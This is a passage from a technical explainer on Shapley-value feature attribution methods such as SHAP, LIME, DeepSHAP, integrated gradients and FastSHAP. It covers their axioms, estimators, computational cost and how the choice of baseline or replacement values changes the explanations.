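The order of arrival makes no difference if a feature always contributes the same amount. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, work this out for a linear model f(x) = Σ wⱼxⱼ + b with independent features, where a removed feature takes its average value. While feature j is missing, it adds wⱼE[xⱼ] to the output, with E[xⱼ] as its average. When it arrives, this term becomes wⱼxⱼ and nothing else changes. Every order gives the same contribution, so the Shapley value is

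φⱼ = wⱼ(xⱼ − E[xⱼ]).

Even a feature with a large coefficient therefore gets zero if its value is average. In the earlier example, f = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 4, both features averaged zero and x₁ = 1/2 contributed 1. If x₁ averaged 1/4 instead, the same input would contribute only 2 × (1/2 − 1/4) = 1/2. The constant φ₀ would rise from 4 to 4.5, because it is the average prediction. Lundberg and Lee give φ₀ = b for linear models, which is correct when every feature averages zero but not in general.

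LIME would give the same attributions here if it used the same replacement values as SHAP, included every feature and applied no penalty. A linear surrogate could then match the model's output exactly for every mask, so the weights would not affect the result. With those settings, SHAP and LIME differ only where features interact.

### Is fair division the right aim?

Rules for dividing earnings fairly among people need a separate justification when they are applied to explanations. Lundberg and Lee argue that an explanation that breaks these rules can behave in unintuitive ways. Its parts may not add up to the prediction, or a feature's attribution may fall even though the model has come to rely on it more. They also prefer weights that follow from stated properties to weights picked by hand. Sundararajan and Najmi doubt the uniqueness claim but still defend the axioms. They consider it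 natural, for example, that a feature the model doesn't use should get zero. They also describe an attribution as a forced linearization of the model, which should preserve any linear structure the model already has.

Kumar and colleagues object that the Shapley value is unique only because of additivity, an axiom with little meaning for explanations. Without it, one could give zero to every dummy feature and divide the total equally among the others. In the review, "not" and "bad" would each get 0.15. Kumar and colleagues concede that this rule would be useless for a linear model because it ignores the sizes of the contributions, but they argue that the Shapley value is just as uninformative for some non-linear models, such as one that multiplies independent features with averages of zero. If x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 0.1, the product is 1 and each feature gets 0.5, although one value is a hundred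 times the other.

Young's theorem weakens the objection to additivity because it derives the Shapley value from consistency instead. The equal-split rule violates consistency. If a new classifier added 0.1 whenever "not" was present, the total would rise to 0.4 and the rule would raise the share of "bad" from 0.15 to 0.2, even though the contributions of "bad" had not changed. The equal split in the multiplication example is also defensible, since replacing either feature with its average reduces the product to zero. But the two equal numbers don't show how sensitive the output is to each feature.

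Another objection is that SHAP doesn't give the kind of explanation people want. Kumar and colleagues cite social science research showing that people usually explain why one thing happened rather than another. SHAP compares the prediction with the average prediction, which may not be an outcome that anyone expected or that any real input would produce. People also leave some causes out of their explanations. Suppose that a beetle grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has at least one of two mutations, and that this beetle has both. People would name the temperature as the cause, because neither mutation was needed on its own. Kumar and colleagues consider this preference incompatible with dividing the result among all three causes. The two only partly conflict, because the Shapley values are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. The temperature still ranks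 first, but the mutations get credit that a person would not give them.

Kumar and colleagues also warn against reading attributions as advice. They consider a model with a single feature, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The average prediction is 0. A person with x = 1 scores 2, so the Shapley value is 2. They might conclude that a higher x would raise the score further, but 2 is the maximum, and at x = 2 the score falls to 1. With only one feature there is nothing to divide, so a different division rule could not solve the problem. The attribution correctly measures how far the score is from the average, but not how the score would change if x changed.

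*Shapley Explanations*, a chapter of the master's thesis *Revisiting Shapley Values* (2022), replies to part of this criticism by making the choice of method depend on the user's question. A loan applicant may ask how the model's output would change if she entered a higher income on the form. She may also ask what would happen if she actually earned more, which is a question about the world, where a higher income might also increase her savings. The thesis argues that these questions need different value functions, and that much of the dispute comes from treating only one of them as legitimate. This is a good reason to state the question first, but it doesn't keep users from taking an attribution as a recommendation.

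Other researchers keep only some of the axioms. Il Idrissi and colleagues consider efficiency essential because it ties the attributions to the prediction, but they let the analyst choose the rest of the rule to suit the purpose. One option is to give some orders of arrival more weight than others. Kumar and colleagues describe a proposal to use only orders in which causes arrive before their effects. For a sentence, one could use only the reading order, which would give −0.1 to "not", 0.4 to "bad" and 0 to "film". *WeightedSHAP* (2022) instead gives up efficiency and keeps linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom, so the attributions no longer have to add up to the prediction.

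### Cancelled effects and interaction indices

Cancellation can hide behaviour that a user needs to know about. In *Shapley Residuals* (2021), Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues construct a model that admits applicants whose score, g + d − 2dg, is positive, where gender g and department d are each coded as 1 or −1. A woman (g = 1) who applies to department 1 scores 0 and is rejected, while a man who applies there scores 2 and is admitted. If both features average zero and are independent, SHAP gives gender and department zero each for the woman's application. Gender raises the expected score by 1 when it is added first and lowers it by 1 when it is added second, so its effects cancel, as the two effects of "bad" do in the review.

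The same paper gives two models that have identical attributions but behave differently. For the input (1, 1, 1), with independent features that average zero, both x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + 2x₂x₃ give every feature a Shapley value of 1. Raising x₂ by a small amount changes the second model's output twice as much as the first's. The researchers propose reporting a residual next to each Shapley value, which measures how far the feature's contributions depart from a fixed amount. The residual is zero for every feature in the first model and nonzero for x₂ and x₃ in the second. In the review, it would be zero for "film" and nonzero for "bad", which would distinguish the two words even though both have a Shapley value of zero.

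An interaction index gives an interaction its own attribution, whereas a residual is only a sign of one. The Shapley-Taylor index, for example, can assign numbers to single features and to pairs. A single word's number is its effect when added to the empty review, which is −0.1 for "not", −0.4 for "bad" and 0 for "film". A pair's number is its joint effect, averaged over the orders in which words can be added. For "not" and "bad" this is 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.8, whether or not "film" is present, and for the other pairs it is zero. The numbers still add up to 0.3, but they now show that "bad" lowers the score on its own and raises it together with "not".

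The added detail makes the explanation longer. Three words have three pairs, but an image with 60 superpixels has 1,770. An index that stops at pairs also spreads any effect of three or more features over those pairs, so longer phrases can cause the same problem that "not bad" causes for single-feature attributions.

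## Computing SHAP values for deep networks

The Shapley formula uses the model's score for every mask, so explaining an image with 50 superpixels takes 2⁵⁰ scores, or about 10¹⁵. A network that processes 1,000 images per second would need more than 35,000 years to compute the scores for one explanation. Some value functions require even more computation. For example, a marginal value function fills in the removed features with values from other inputs, regardless of the kept features, and averages the resulting scores. With 100 such inputs, each mask takes 100 runs of the network instead of one.

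### Why exact values are out of reach

Exact SHAP values can be computed quickly for some models. The attributions of a linear model follow directly from its coefficients, and TreeSHAP computes exact marginal values for decision trees in time proportional to the size of the tree. For neural networks, exact computation is NP-hard, so a method whose running time grew only polynomially with the size of the network would also solve a large family of problems for which no such method is known. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, point out that the problem is NP-hard even for a single neuron with binary inputs and a sigmoid (S-shaped) activation function.

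SHAP values are hard to compute exactly because they can be used to solve a hard counting problem. Suppose a network outputs 1 if its binary inputs satisfy some logical formula, and 0 otherwise. If removed features take uniformly random values, φ₀ is the average output, which equals the share of all possible inputs that satisfy the formula. The attributions add up to f(x) − φ₀, so anyone who could compute them quickly could recover φ₀ and count the satisfying inputs quickly. Computer scientists consider this counting problem even harder than the problems in NP.

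Marzouk and colleagues traced the difficulty of computing exact SHAP values to a network's width, the number of neurons per layer. They studied binarised networks, in which all weights and activations are either −1 or 1. The problem is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer, but for any fixed width, the computing time grows only polynomially with the depth and the number of inputs. Their proof converts the network into a chain of small arrays. The conversion time includes the factor R^W, where W is the width and R is the number of matching inputs required to activate a neuron. With R = 10 and 100 neurons per layer, this factor is 10¹⁰⁰, so computing exact values is still impractical for networks of ordinary width.

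### Sampling orders and masks

The simplest estimator, permutation sampling, averages each feature's marginal contribution over a few random orders instead of all of them. With 50 superpixels, each order needs 49 new scores, because all orders share the empty and full masks. Ten orders therefore need 492 scores, including those two. As in the three-word example, the changes within each order add up to the difference between the full-mask and empty-mask scores, so the estimates satisfy local accuracy even with one order.

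Štrumbelj and Kononenko's earlier method samples separately for each feature. This takes about twice as many scores, according to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022), a comparison of 24 algorithms. But the method can take more samples for features whose contributions vary a lot and fewer for features that hardly matter.

KernelSHAP draws random masks, with probabilities proportional to the Shapley kernel, and solves the weighted regression on this sample. Every score helps to estimate all attributions, whereas in permutation sampling a score affects at most two of them. Lundberg and Lee tested the difference in 2017 on two decision trees, one that used all of its 10 features and one that used only 3 of 100. For one feature of one input per tree, they repeated each estimate 200 times at every sample size. KernelSHAP came close to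 the true value with fewer model runs than sampling based on the Shapley formula, while LIME could settle on a clearly different value. The test was small and used only decision trees, so it is weak evidence about deep networks. It also used a version of KernelSHAP with a lasso penalty, which helps when most features are irrelevant.

Chen, Covert and colleagues ran a broader comparison on boosted trees, which are sums of many small decision trees. A variant of KernelSHAP converged fastest on datasets with 10 and 79 features. On a dataset with 280 features, the methods that sample separately for each feature did better. The researchers suspected that irrelevant features caused this. When they added 100 irrelevant features to the smallest dataset, the adaptive methods slowed down least.

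### Pairing each mask with its opposite

The variant that did well on the smaller datasets uses paired sampling, which Covert and Lee proposed for KernelSHAP in *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020). Whenever the algorithm draws a mask, it also scores the opposite mask, which keeps exactly the features that the first one removes. In the review "not bad film", the four pairs are:

| Mask with "not" | Score | Opposite mask | Score | Difference |
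|---|---|---|---|---|
| not, bad, film | 0.8 | none | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| not, bad | 0.8 | film | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| not, film | 0.4 | bad | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| not | 0.4 | bad, film | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The mask that contains "not" always scores 0.3 higher, regardless of which masks contain "bad" and "film". An additive formula with 0.3 for "not" and 0 for the other two words fits these differences perfectly, and these are the exact Shapley values. Taking differences removes the interaction that prevented an additive formula from fitting the original table.

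In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) prove why pairing each mask with its opposite works. Any value function is the sum of an odd part, which changes sign when a mask is swapped for its opposite, and an even part, which stays the same. The Shapley values depend only on the odd part. With paired masks, the regression fits the two parts separately, so the even part can't distort the attributions.

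Mayer and Wüthrich showed in *Shapley Values* (2025) that KernelSHAP with paired sampling recovers the exact values when no more than two features interact at a time. In their example, 256 sampled masks were enough for very accurate estimates on average. When more than two features interact at a time, pairing usually helps but is not guaranteed to, because the second mask of each pair is not drawn independently.

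### Better use of a fixed number of model runs

Running the network usually takes far longer than solving the regression, so researchers compare estimators by their error after a fixed number of runs. Three recent methods change different parts of KernelSHAP.

*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) introduced Leverage SHAP, which changes how likely each mask is to be drawn. KernelSHAP favours very small and very large masks. With 50 features, about 23% of its random draws keep or remove exactly one feature. Leverage SHAP reduces this share to 4% by first picking the number of kept features, with every number equally likely, and then a random mask of that size. Musco and Witter derived this rule from leverage scores, which measure how much a regression depends on each row of its data. On eight datasets, Leverage SHAP had about half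 the error of the KernelSHAP version in shap, the standard SHAP library, even though that version already used paired sampling.

Musco and Witter also proved that, for a fixed accuracy and a fixed chance of failure, a number of runs roughly proportional to M log M is enough to make the regression's squared error nearly as small as it would be with all 2^M masks. Later work proved a guarantee for KernelSHAP too. But if the features interact strongly, even the best additive fit has a large squared error, and the attributions can then have sizeable errors even when the squared error is close to that minimum. Musco and Witter note that guaranteeing a small percentage error for each network would again be NP-hard.

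In *PolySHAP*, Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (January 2026) add products of features, such as "not" × "bad", to the surrogate regression and then divide each product's coefficient equally among its features. They prove that adding all the products of two features gives the same attributions as paired KernelSHAP, provided there are enough masks to fit them. Pairing therefore accounts for these products without estimating them. Improving on paired KernelSHAP requires products of three features, and 60 features have 34,220 of those. In their experiments, three-feature products helped most on tables with few columns, and the gains were modest at 60 features or more.

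OddSHAP, from February 2026, avoids most of these terms. It fits boosted trees to the sampled masks and uses the trees to find the most important interactions in the odd part of the value function. The final regression includes only those interactions. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues compared OddSHAP with other estimators on 30 predictions per model, using about 100 masks per feature. The table gives the mean squared error in units of 10⁻⁵ for two deep networks and one boosted-tree model.

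| Estimator | DistilBERT, 14 word pieces (1,440 masks) | Vision transformer, 16 image patches (1,705 masks) | Boosted trees, 30 columns (2,281 masks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 62 | 12 | 11 |
| Leverage SHAP | 7.7 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| PolySHAP, third order | 8.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| RegressionMSR | 3.1 | 1.0 | 30 |
| OddSHAP | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.42 |

RegressionMSR fits boosted trees to the scores, computes the trees' Shapley values exactly and corrects for what the trees missed. On DistilBERT, the typical error per word piece was about 0.025 with permutation sampling and 0.007 with OddSHAP. Both used less than a tenth of the 16,384 masks that exact values require. OddSHAP had the best average rank over all eight models in the test, but RegressionMSR did slightly better on both deep networks.

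The two deep networks had only 14 and 16 features because the researchers needed exact values for comparison, and computing these requires evaluating the network on every mask. For larger inputs they used tree models, whose exact values are quick to compute. However, an estimator's accuracy on trees is a poor guide to its accuracy on networks. One estimator in the same benchmark, which assumes that groups of five or more features never interact, was among the best on most tree models but much worse on both networks, where the researchers found that such large interactions matter. Claims about how accurate these estimators are for a deep network with 60 superpixels are therefore still largely extrapolation.

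### DeepSHAP

An analyst who has the network's weights can avoid masks. DeepSHAP, which builds on a method called DeepLIFT, runs the network on the input and on a baseline. It then works backwards from the output, dividing the difference between the two scores among the units of each layer until it reaches the input.

The central quantity is the multiplier. If unit u contributes φ to the change in unit v, and u itself differs by Δu between the input and the baseline, the multiplier from u to v is m(u → v) = φ/Δu. It works like an average slope. Multipliers combine across layers by a chain rule:

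m(i → output) = Σⱼ m(i → j) · m(j → output),

where the sum runs over the units j between input feature i and the output. The attribution is then

φᵢ ≈ m(i → output) · (xᵢ − bᵢ),

with bᵢ as the feature's baseline value. Lundberg and Lee chose this scheme because the Shapley values of simple components, such as a linear layer, an activation function with one input or a maximum, are easy to compute exactly. The approximation lies in combining them.

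The error appears even in a network with one neuron. Let f(a, b) = ReLU(2a + b − 2), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The input is a = b = 1 and the baseline is a = b = 0. The sum inside the ReLU rises from −2 to 1, a change of 3, while the output rises from 0 to 1, so the multiplier of the ReLU is 1/3. The multipliers from a and b to the sum are their weights, 2 and 1. By the chain rule, a gets 2 × 1/3 × 1 = 2/3 and b gets 1 × 1/3 × 1 = 1/3.

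The exact Shapley values are instead 1/2 for each feature. The output is ReLU(0) = 0 with only a present, ReLU(−1) = 0 with only b present, and 1 with both present, so the features share the output equally. DeepSHAP's attributions have the correct total but split it in proportion to the sizes of the weights, because the ReLU's single multiplier can't reflect that neither feature switches the neuron on alone. More computing time doesn't remove this error, whereas KernelSHAP's sampling error shrinks as more masks are sampled.

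The original DeepSHAP used the average input as its only baseline. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) show that for non-linear models, the correct way to approximate marginal Shapley values is to explain the input against many baselines separately and average the attributions. DeepSHAP takes roughly one forward and one backward pass per baseline, regardless of the number of features, so it can give every pixel its own attribution.

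Chen, Lundberg and Lee measured DeepSHAP's speed on a convolutional network whose outputs fed into boosted trees that recognised handwritten zeros. It was about ten times faster than KernelSHAP, LIME and Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method, each of which used 100,000 samples. When used to explain the errors of a mortality model, it was about a hundred times faster. The ratios depend on the number of samples, and both tests involved tree models rather than a neural network alone. The researchers also warn that DeepSHAP lacks some guarantees. For instance, two networks that compute the same function may get different attributions. They recommend it for debugging and for finding leads to investigate. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest slower methods with such guarantees, or simpler models.

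Other methods reduce the error but have drawbacks. Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation passes averages and variances through the layers instead of single values. Chen, Covert and colleagues report that it is less biased than DeepLIFT but can take up to M² network runs. Shapley Explanation Networks are easier to explain because each unit has only a few inputs, but this restricts the architecture, and they tend to predict less accurately than ordinary networks.

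### Integrated and expected gradients

Integrated gradients also need access to the network. The gradient gives the rate at which the score changes when a feature changes slightly. At the input itself, it can be zero even for an important feature, for example when the score has levelled off near 1. Integrated gradients therefore add up the gradient along a straight line from the baseline b to the input x:

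φᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + t(x − b)) dt.

In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over a few dozen or a few hundred points on the line.

For ReLU(2a + b − 2), the line passes through the points (t, t), where the sum inside the ReLU is 3t − 2. The neuron is off until t = 2/3. On the last third of the line, the gradients are 2 for a and 1 for b, so the attributions are again 2/3 and 1/3. Here, DeepSHAP's multiplier equals the fraction of the line where the neuron is on. In deeper networks the two methods usually disagree, because DeepSHAP uses only the two ends of the line.

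These numbers are Aumann-Shapley values, which extend the Shapley value to games where players can take part to any degree. The calculation moves both features gradually and together from absent to present, so it never includes an input with feature a fully present and feature b fully absent. These values differ from SHAP values partly by definition, because SHAP marks each feature as present (1) or absent (0) and cannot represent a half-present one.

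Expected gradients, which some software calls GradientSHAP, replace the single baseline with a set of inputs, usually from the training data. Each step draws one baseline and one random point on the line from it to the input, computes the gradient there and multiplies it by the difference between input and baseline. The attribution is the average of these products over many steps. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, so the method can use many baselines without computing gradients at many points along each line. For text, the method gives an attribution to each number in a word's vector, and the analyst has to add these up to get one attribution per word.

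### Adding features in groups

The Owen value is a variant of the Shapley value for features that belong to groups, such as the words of a phrase or neighbouring regions of an image. It averages only over orders in which each group's features are added consecutively. If groups contain smaller groups, the same rule applies at every level.

In the three-word review, grouping "not" and "bad" makes no difference, since the four allowed orders still give 0.3, 0 and 0. Interactions among more words can change the result, so the grouping is part of the explanation. In the earlier example, where the score is 1 only when three words appear together, each word has a Shapley value of 1/3. If two of the words form a group, the third arrives last in half of the allowed orders and gets 1/2, while the grouped words get 1/4 each.

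Grouping features saves time because many masks never have to be evaluated. The shap library's PartitionExplainer, which uses Owen values, arranges the features in a tree and works down from large groups to small ones. If the tree is balanced, the number of masks grows with the square of the number of features instead of exponentially. The analyst can also leave some groups undivided, so in an image, a patch of sky can get one attribution while the details of a face get many.

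L-Shapley and C-Shapley save time by considering only combinations of a feature with its neighbours. Chen, Covert and colleagues recommend these methods for images and text, where nearby features are closely related. The estimates are biased if distant features interact, as they might when the last sentence of a review reverses the first.

### Training a network to produce explanations

All of these methods start again with each new input. FastSHAP, which Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) introduced in *FastSHAP*, trains a second network, the explainer, that takes an input and returns all its attributions in a single pass. Training does not require any known Shapley values. Each step draws an input x, a class y and a mask s, and reduces the squared error

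(v(s) − v(0) − Σ sᵢφᵢ(x, y))²,

where v(s) is the classifier's score under mask s, v(0) is the score with everything removed, and φᵢ(x, y) is the explainer's attribution for feature i. This is KernelSHAP's regression, solved for all inputs at once. If the attributions don't add up to the right total, a correction divides the gap equally among the features. An ideal explainer with enough data would return the exact Shapley values.

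By default, FastSHAP trains another network to imitate the classifier when some features are missing. This network learns to predict the classifier's average output over inputs that share the kept features, so the attributions are conditional Shapley values. The network runs once per mask, while a marginal value function averages the classifier's output over many background inputs.

On three tabular datasets with 12, 60 and 96 features, KernelSHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 model runs per explanation to match the explainer's accuracy. This comparison excludes the explainer's training, which has to be repeated for every new classifier. The approach is worthwhile when many predictions of one classifier have to be explained, such as in a hospital that explains every scan. The explainer's errors are also harder to reduce, because a user who doubts an explanation cannot improve it by drawing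 more masks. Chen, Covert and colleagues add that separate training runs produce somewhat different explainers.

ViT Shapley applies the same idea to vision transformers, which divide an image into a grid of patches, often 14 × 14. The network's attention step, which combines information from different patches, can leave out a patch, so there is no need to paint it grey. With 196 patches, using 100 masks per patch would take almost 20,000 network runs per image, while the trained explainer takes a single pass.

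### Choosing a method

For images, the choice of method depends mainly on how fine the explanation should be. With 20 to 60 superpixels and 100 masks per feature, paired KernelSHAP or one of its successors needs a few thousand network runs. Explaining every pixel is practical only with DeepSHAP, gradients or a trained explainer. Chen, Covert and colleagues doubt that single pixels mean much to a reader, which is another reason to group them into superpixels.

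Words in a text can be grouped naturally into sentences. A 300-word review would take about 30,000 runs at 100 masks per word, but if it has ten sentences and each is treated as one feature, 1,024 runs give the exact SHAP values for the sentences. An analyst could start with the sentences and then explain the words in only the most important sentence.

These numbers matter most when the classifier is a large language model, because each mask requires running a very large network. The analyst can ask the model whether a review is positive or negative and use the probability of the answer "positive" as the score. If the model is available only over the internet, its gradients are usually unavailable, which rules out DeepSHAP and expected gradients. ProxySPEX, designed for language models, fits boosted trees to a small sample of masks. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco report that it beats KernelSHAP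 with fewer than five masks per feature (under 1,500 runs for the 300-word review), but that its advantage disappears with larger samples.

Many users leave this choice to the shap library's automatic setting. In versions released up to 2025, this setting uses special algorithms for linear models and trees. For other models, it computes exact values for tables with up to 10 columns, uses permutation sampling for wider tables, and computes Owen values for text and images. Users have to request DeepSHAP, expected gradients or KernelSHAP by name. By default, KernelSHAP draws 2M + 2,048 masks for M features, which is 2,148 for 50 superpixels.

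Two studies that both report "SHAP values" may have computed different quantities, partly because they can use different value functions. Aanes (2026), in *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation*, notes that shap mainly estimates marginal values, whereas the R package shapr estimates conditional ones. Chen, Covert and colleagues ask researchers to report the value function, the baselines and the estimator, and to check whether the estimates have converged. One common check is to stop sampling once the largest standard deviation falls below a threshold. They point out that two features with similar attributions can still swap ranks after that, and propose sampling until the order is unlikely to change.

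## How the choice of parts and replacement values changes the explanation

Before SHAP or LIME can mask an input, the analyst has to decide what counts as a feature and what replaces a removed one. These decisions determine the classifier scores used to calculate the explanation, so drawing more masks cannot correct a bad choice.

### Common replacement values

In images, the simplest replacement, or fill, is a single colour, such as black or the average grey of the training images. By default, LIME uses the superpixel's own mean colour. Other fills are blur, random noise and inpainting, in which a generative network generates plausible content for the gap. In text, the analyst can delete a word or replace it with a placeholder or another word. In tables, the usual replacements are zero, the column's average and values from other rows.

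A good fill removes the feature's information and adds none of its own. To test the removal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) filled in the whole bird in 1,000 photographs and measured how often the image network Inception still chose the correct class (*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*).

| Fill for the bird | Correct classifications |
|---|---|
| none (original photograph) | 92.3% |
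| blur | 26.4% |
| grey | 13.3% |
| inpainting | 8.9% |
| random noise | 4.4% |

Blurring and greying leave the bird's outline visible, which may explain why the network still recognised so many birds. When the researchers blurred 2,000 whole photographs, the score of the correct class still averaged 0.32, compared with 0.001 for random guessing. If SHAP used this blur as its baseline, φ₀ would average 0.32, and the attributions would not explain that part of the score.

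### Features that match their replacement

With a single baseline, a feature whose value equals its replacement always gets an attribution of zero. If a network recognises a black cat on snow and the analyst paints removed patches black, masking the cat doesn't change the image. Then v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every patch i of the cat and every set S, so all the attribution goes to the snow. Integrated gradients have the same problem, because they multiply by xᵢ − bᵢ, which is zero. With a white baseline, the attribution would go to the cat, and the snow would get zero.

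*A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) discusses the maximum distance baseline as one remedy for baselines that match parts of the input. It gives each pixel the value furthest from its own. Its drawback, according to the paper, is that the analyst can't choose the model output from which the attributions start. Using many baselines also helps, since few of them will match the input in the same places.

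In tables, zero can be an arbitrary baseline. If a column codes men as 0 and women as 1, a zero baseline gives a man's gender no attribution, and reversing the code gives a woman's gender none instead. Chen, Covert and colleagues point out that the average is a safer baseline because the coding no longer matters. A person of average height then gets zero attribution for height, which is reasonable if the question is how this person differs from the average, whereas a zero for the black cat is misleading.

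### Masked inputs unlike the training data

A fill can also add misleading information. In one of Agarwal and Nguyen's examples, a network gave a photograph a score of 0.83 for "freight car". Greying out part of the car lowered the score to 0.39, but greying out the background, with the car still visible, lowered it to 0.003. The network probably responded to the grey patches, which never appeared in its training photographs, so the larger drop does not show that the background matters more than the car.

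They also examined 100,000 grey-masked images that LIME had generated from 200 photographs. The network assigned about 20.5% of them to three of its 1,000 classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom). LIME fits its surrogate to the network's scores for these images, which depend partly on the pattern of the grey areas as well as on what they hide.

Researchers call this distortion missingness bias. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives an example from a vision transformer that correctly classified a brain scan as "tumor". When black squares covered irrelevant patches, the network switched to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. An attribution method would then count those irrelevant patches as evidence for a tumour.

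They measure the bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class c on masked and on complete inputs:

bias = Σ p_masked(c) · ln(p_masked(c) / p_complete(c)), with the sum running over all classes.

The result is zero if masking leaves the shares unchanged. If the network classifies half of the complete scans as tumours but only 10% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37. A shift towards "healthy" can be correct, because some masks cover the tumour. But the shift persisted when the researchers avoided masking the central patches, where tumours were most likely to be.

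Sridhar and colleagues' correction, MCal, leaves the network unchanged and applies a linear formula to its class scores. With two classes, the formula has only six adjustable numbers. They fit the formula so that the corrected prediction on a masked input matches the network's prediction on the complete one. On brain scans, the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest after the correction were better at preserving the prediction on their own. MCal also reduced the bias for a language model answering medical exam questions and for boosted trees on patient tables. But the formula receives only the class scores, so it can't recover evidence that the network has already lost. The explanation also describes the corrected classifier, which may differ from the one in use.

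### Generated fills

Agarwal and Nguyen instead changed the fill from grey to inpainting, and called the resulting version of LIME LIME-G. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they drew a box around the area that each explanation highlighted and compared it with a box that people had drawn around the object. The two boxes overlapped too little for 28.05% of images with LIME and 26.55% with LIME-G. The deletion score measures how high the class score stays as pixels are removed, from most to least important, so lower is better. It was 0.136 with LIME and 0.117 with LIME-G. A third measure showed practically no difference.

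These gains are modest, and the deletion test also replaces pixels with grey. LIME-G had a clearer advantage in consistency. When the researchers repeated each explanation with five different sets of 500 masks, LIME-G's results varied less than LIME's, especially with 150 superpixels per image. For birds and medium-sized objects, though, LIME was often more consistent.

Inpainting works best when the surroundings are intact, but many of LIME's masks remove the background. When the generator filled in the background around a lone bird, it added feathers and beaks. Inpainting 1,000 masked images at 0.2 seconds each also adds more than three minutes to one explanation.

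A more basic problem is that a good generator may restore what the mask was supposed to remove. In the freight-car photograph, the generator completed the partly hidden car, so the score fell less than when the hidden part was filled with grey. This is a fault if the aim is to find out what happens without that part of the car, but not if it is to find out what the rest of the photograph already implies.

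### Missing parts in transformers and texts

With a vision transformer, the analyst can drop patches instead of filling them. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows examples in which vision transformers classify images correctly with some patches dropped. ResNet-50, a convolutional network that needs a value for every pixel, misclassifies the same images when they are partly masked. The paper concludes that dropping patches avoids missingness bias, although a handful of examples can't show that this holds in general. Sridhar and colleagues found the bias in a vision transformer when they painted patches black, so using a transformer is not enough by itself to prevent it.

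In text, a replacement word has its own meaning. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) studies the review "plot is fun but confusing", which a BERT classifier rates as negative. If the mask keeps only "is fun but", a language model can fill the gaps to give "practice is fun but brief", for which the probability of "negative" is 0.51. Restoring "plot" gives "plot is fun but brief" and lowers the probability to 0.03. "Plot" therefore appears to count strongly against the negative rating, but much of the difference comes from the odd word "practice".

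Lu's reference ranking puts "plot" second, after "confusing", among the words that support the negative rating. Explanations usually misplaced "plot" and "but", whether the replacement words were random or fit the context. The reference ranking is uncertain, because Lu used a quantitative test to choose it from rankings that language researchers suggested. Lu recommends replacement words that carry no information about the class, and approximates them by weighting the samples by the classifier's uncertainty.

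### Three value functions

Different replacement values correspond to different value functions. Let S be the set of kept features, R the set of removed features, x the input being explained, and X a random input from the data.

With a single baseline b, the value function is

v(S) = f(x_S, b_R).

The marginal value function averages over removed values drawn regardless of the kept ones:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)].

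The conditional value function averages only over inputs that agree with the kept values:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

Replacing parts of an image with grey patches uses a single baseline, taking values from randomly chosen rows of a table is the marginal approach, and inpainting roughly approximates the conditional approach. Sarpong and Commey note that the marginal and conditional functions agree when the features are independent but otherwise generally give different Shapley values.

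For example, a model might take two features, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model uses only x₁, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the input to be explained, both features are 1.

| Features kept | Marginal score | Conditional score | Score with baseline (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
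| **Attributions of x₁ and x₂** | **0.5 and 0** | **0.25 and 0.25** | **1 and 0** |

The marginal and conditional scores differ only when the mask keeps only x₂. The marginal function draws x₁ at random, so the average stays at 0.5. Under the conditional function, x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, so the score rises to 1. Whichever feature is added first then contributes 0.5 and the other contributes nothing, so each gets 0.25 when averaged over the two orders. A baseline of (1, 1) matches the input, so both features would get zero.

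### Marginal or conditional values?

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use this case to argue for marginal values. They distinguish the features of a real object from the numbers entered into a program. Learning the value of one feature of a real object changes what we expect of the others, but a program's inputs can be changed separately. Typing a new value for x₂ changes neither x₁ nor the output, so an explanation of the program should give x₂ an attribution of zero.

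Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations and used marginal expectations as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues think the marginal expectations are the right definition. They wanted to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional expectations more accurately.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) had tried to do that in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. They want v(S) to be the best estimate of the prediction given only the values of the features in S. If "best" means the smallest expected squared error, this estimate is the conditional expectation. Marginal values also require the model's output for impossible inputs, such as (0, 1) in the case above. This does no harm there because the model ignores x₂, but training does little to constrain a deep network's output for such inputs.

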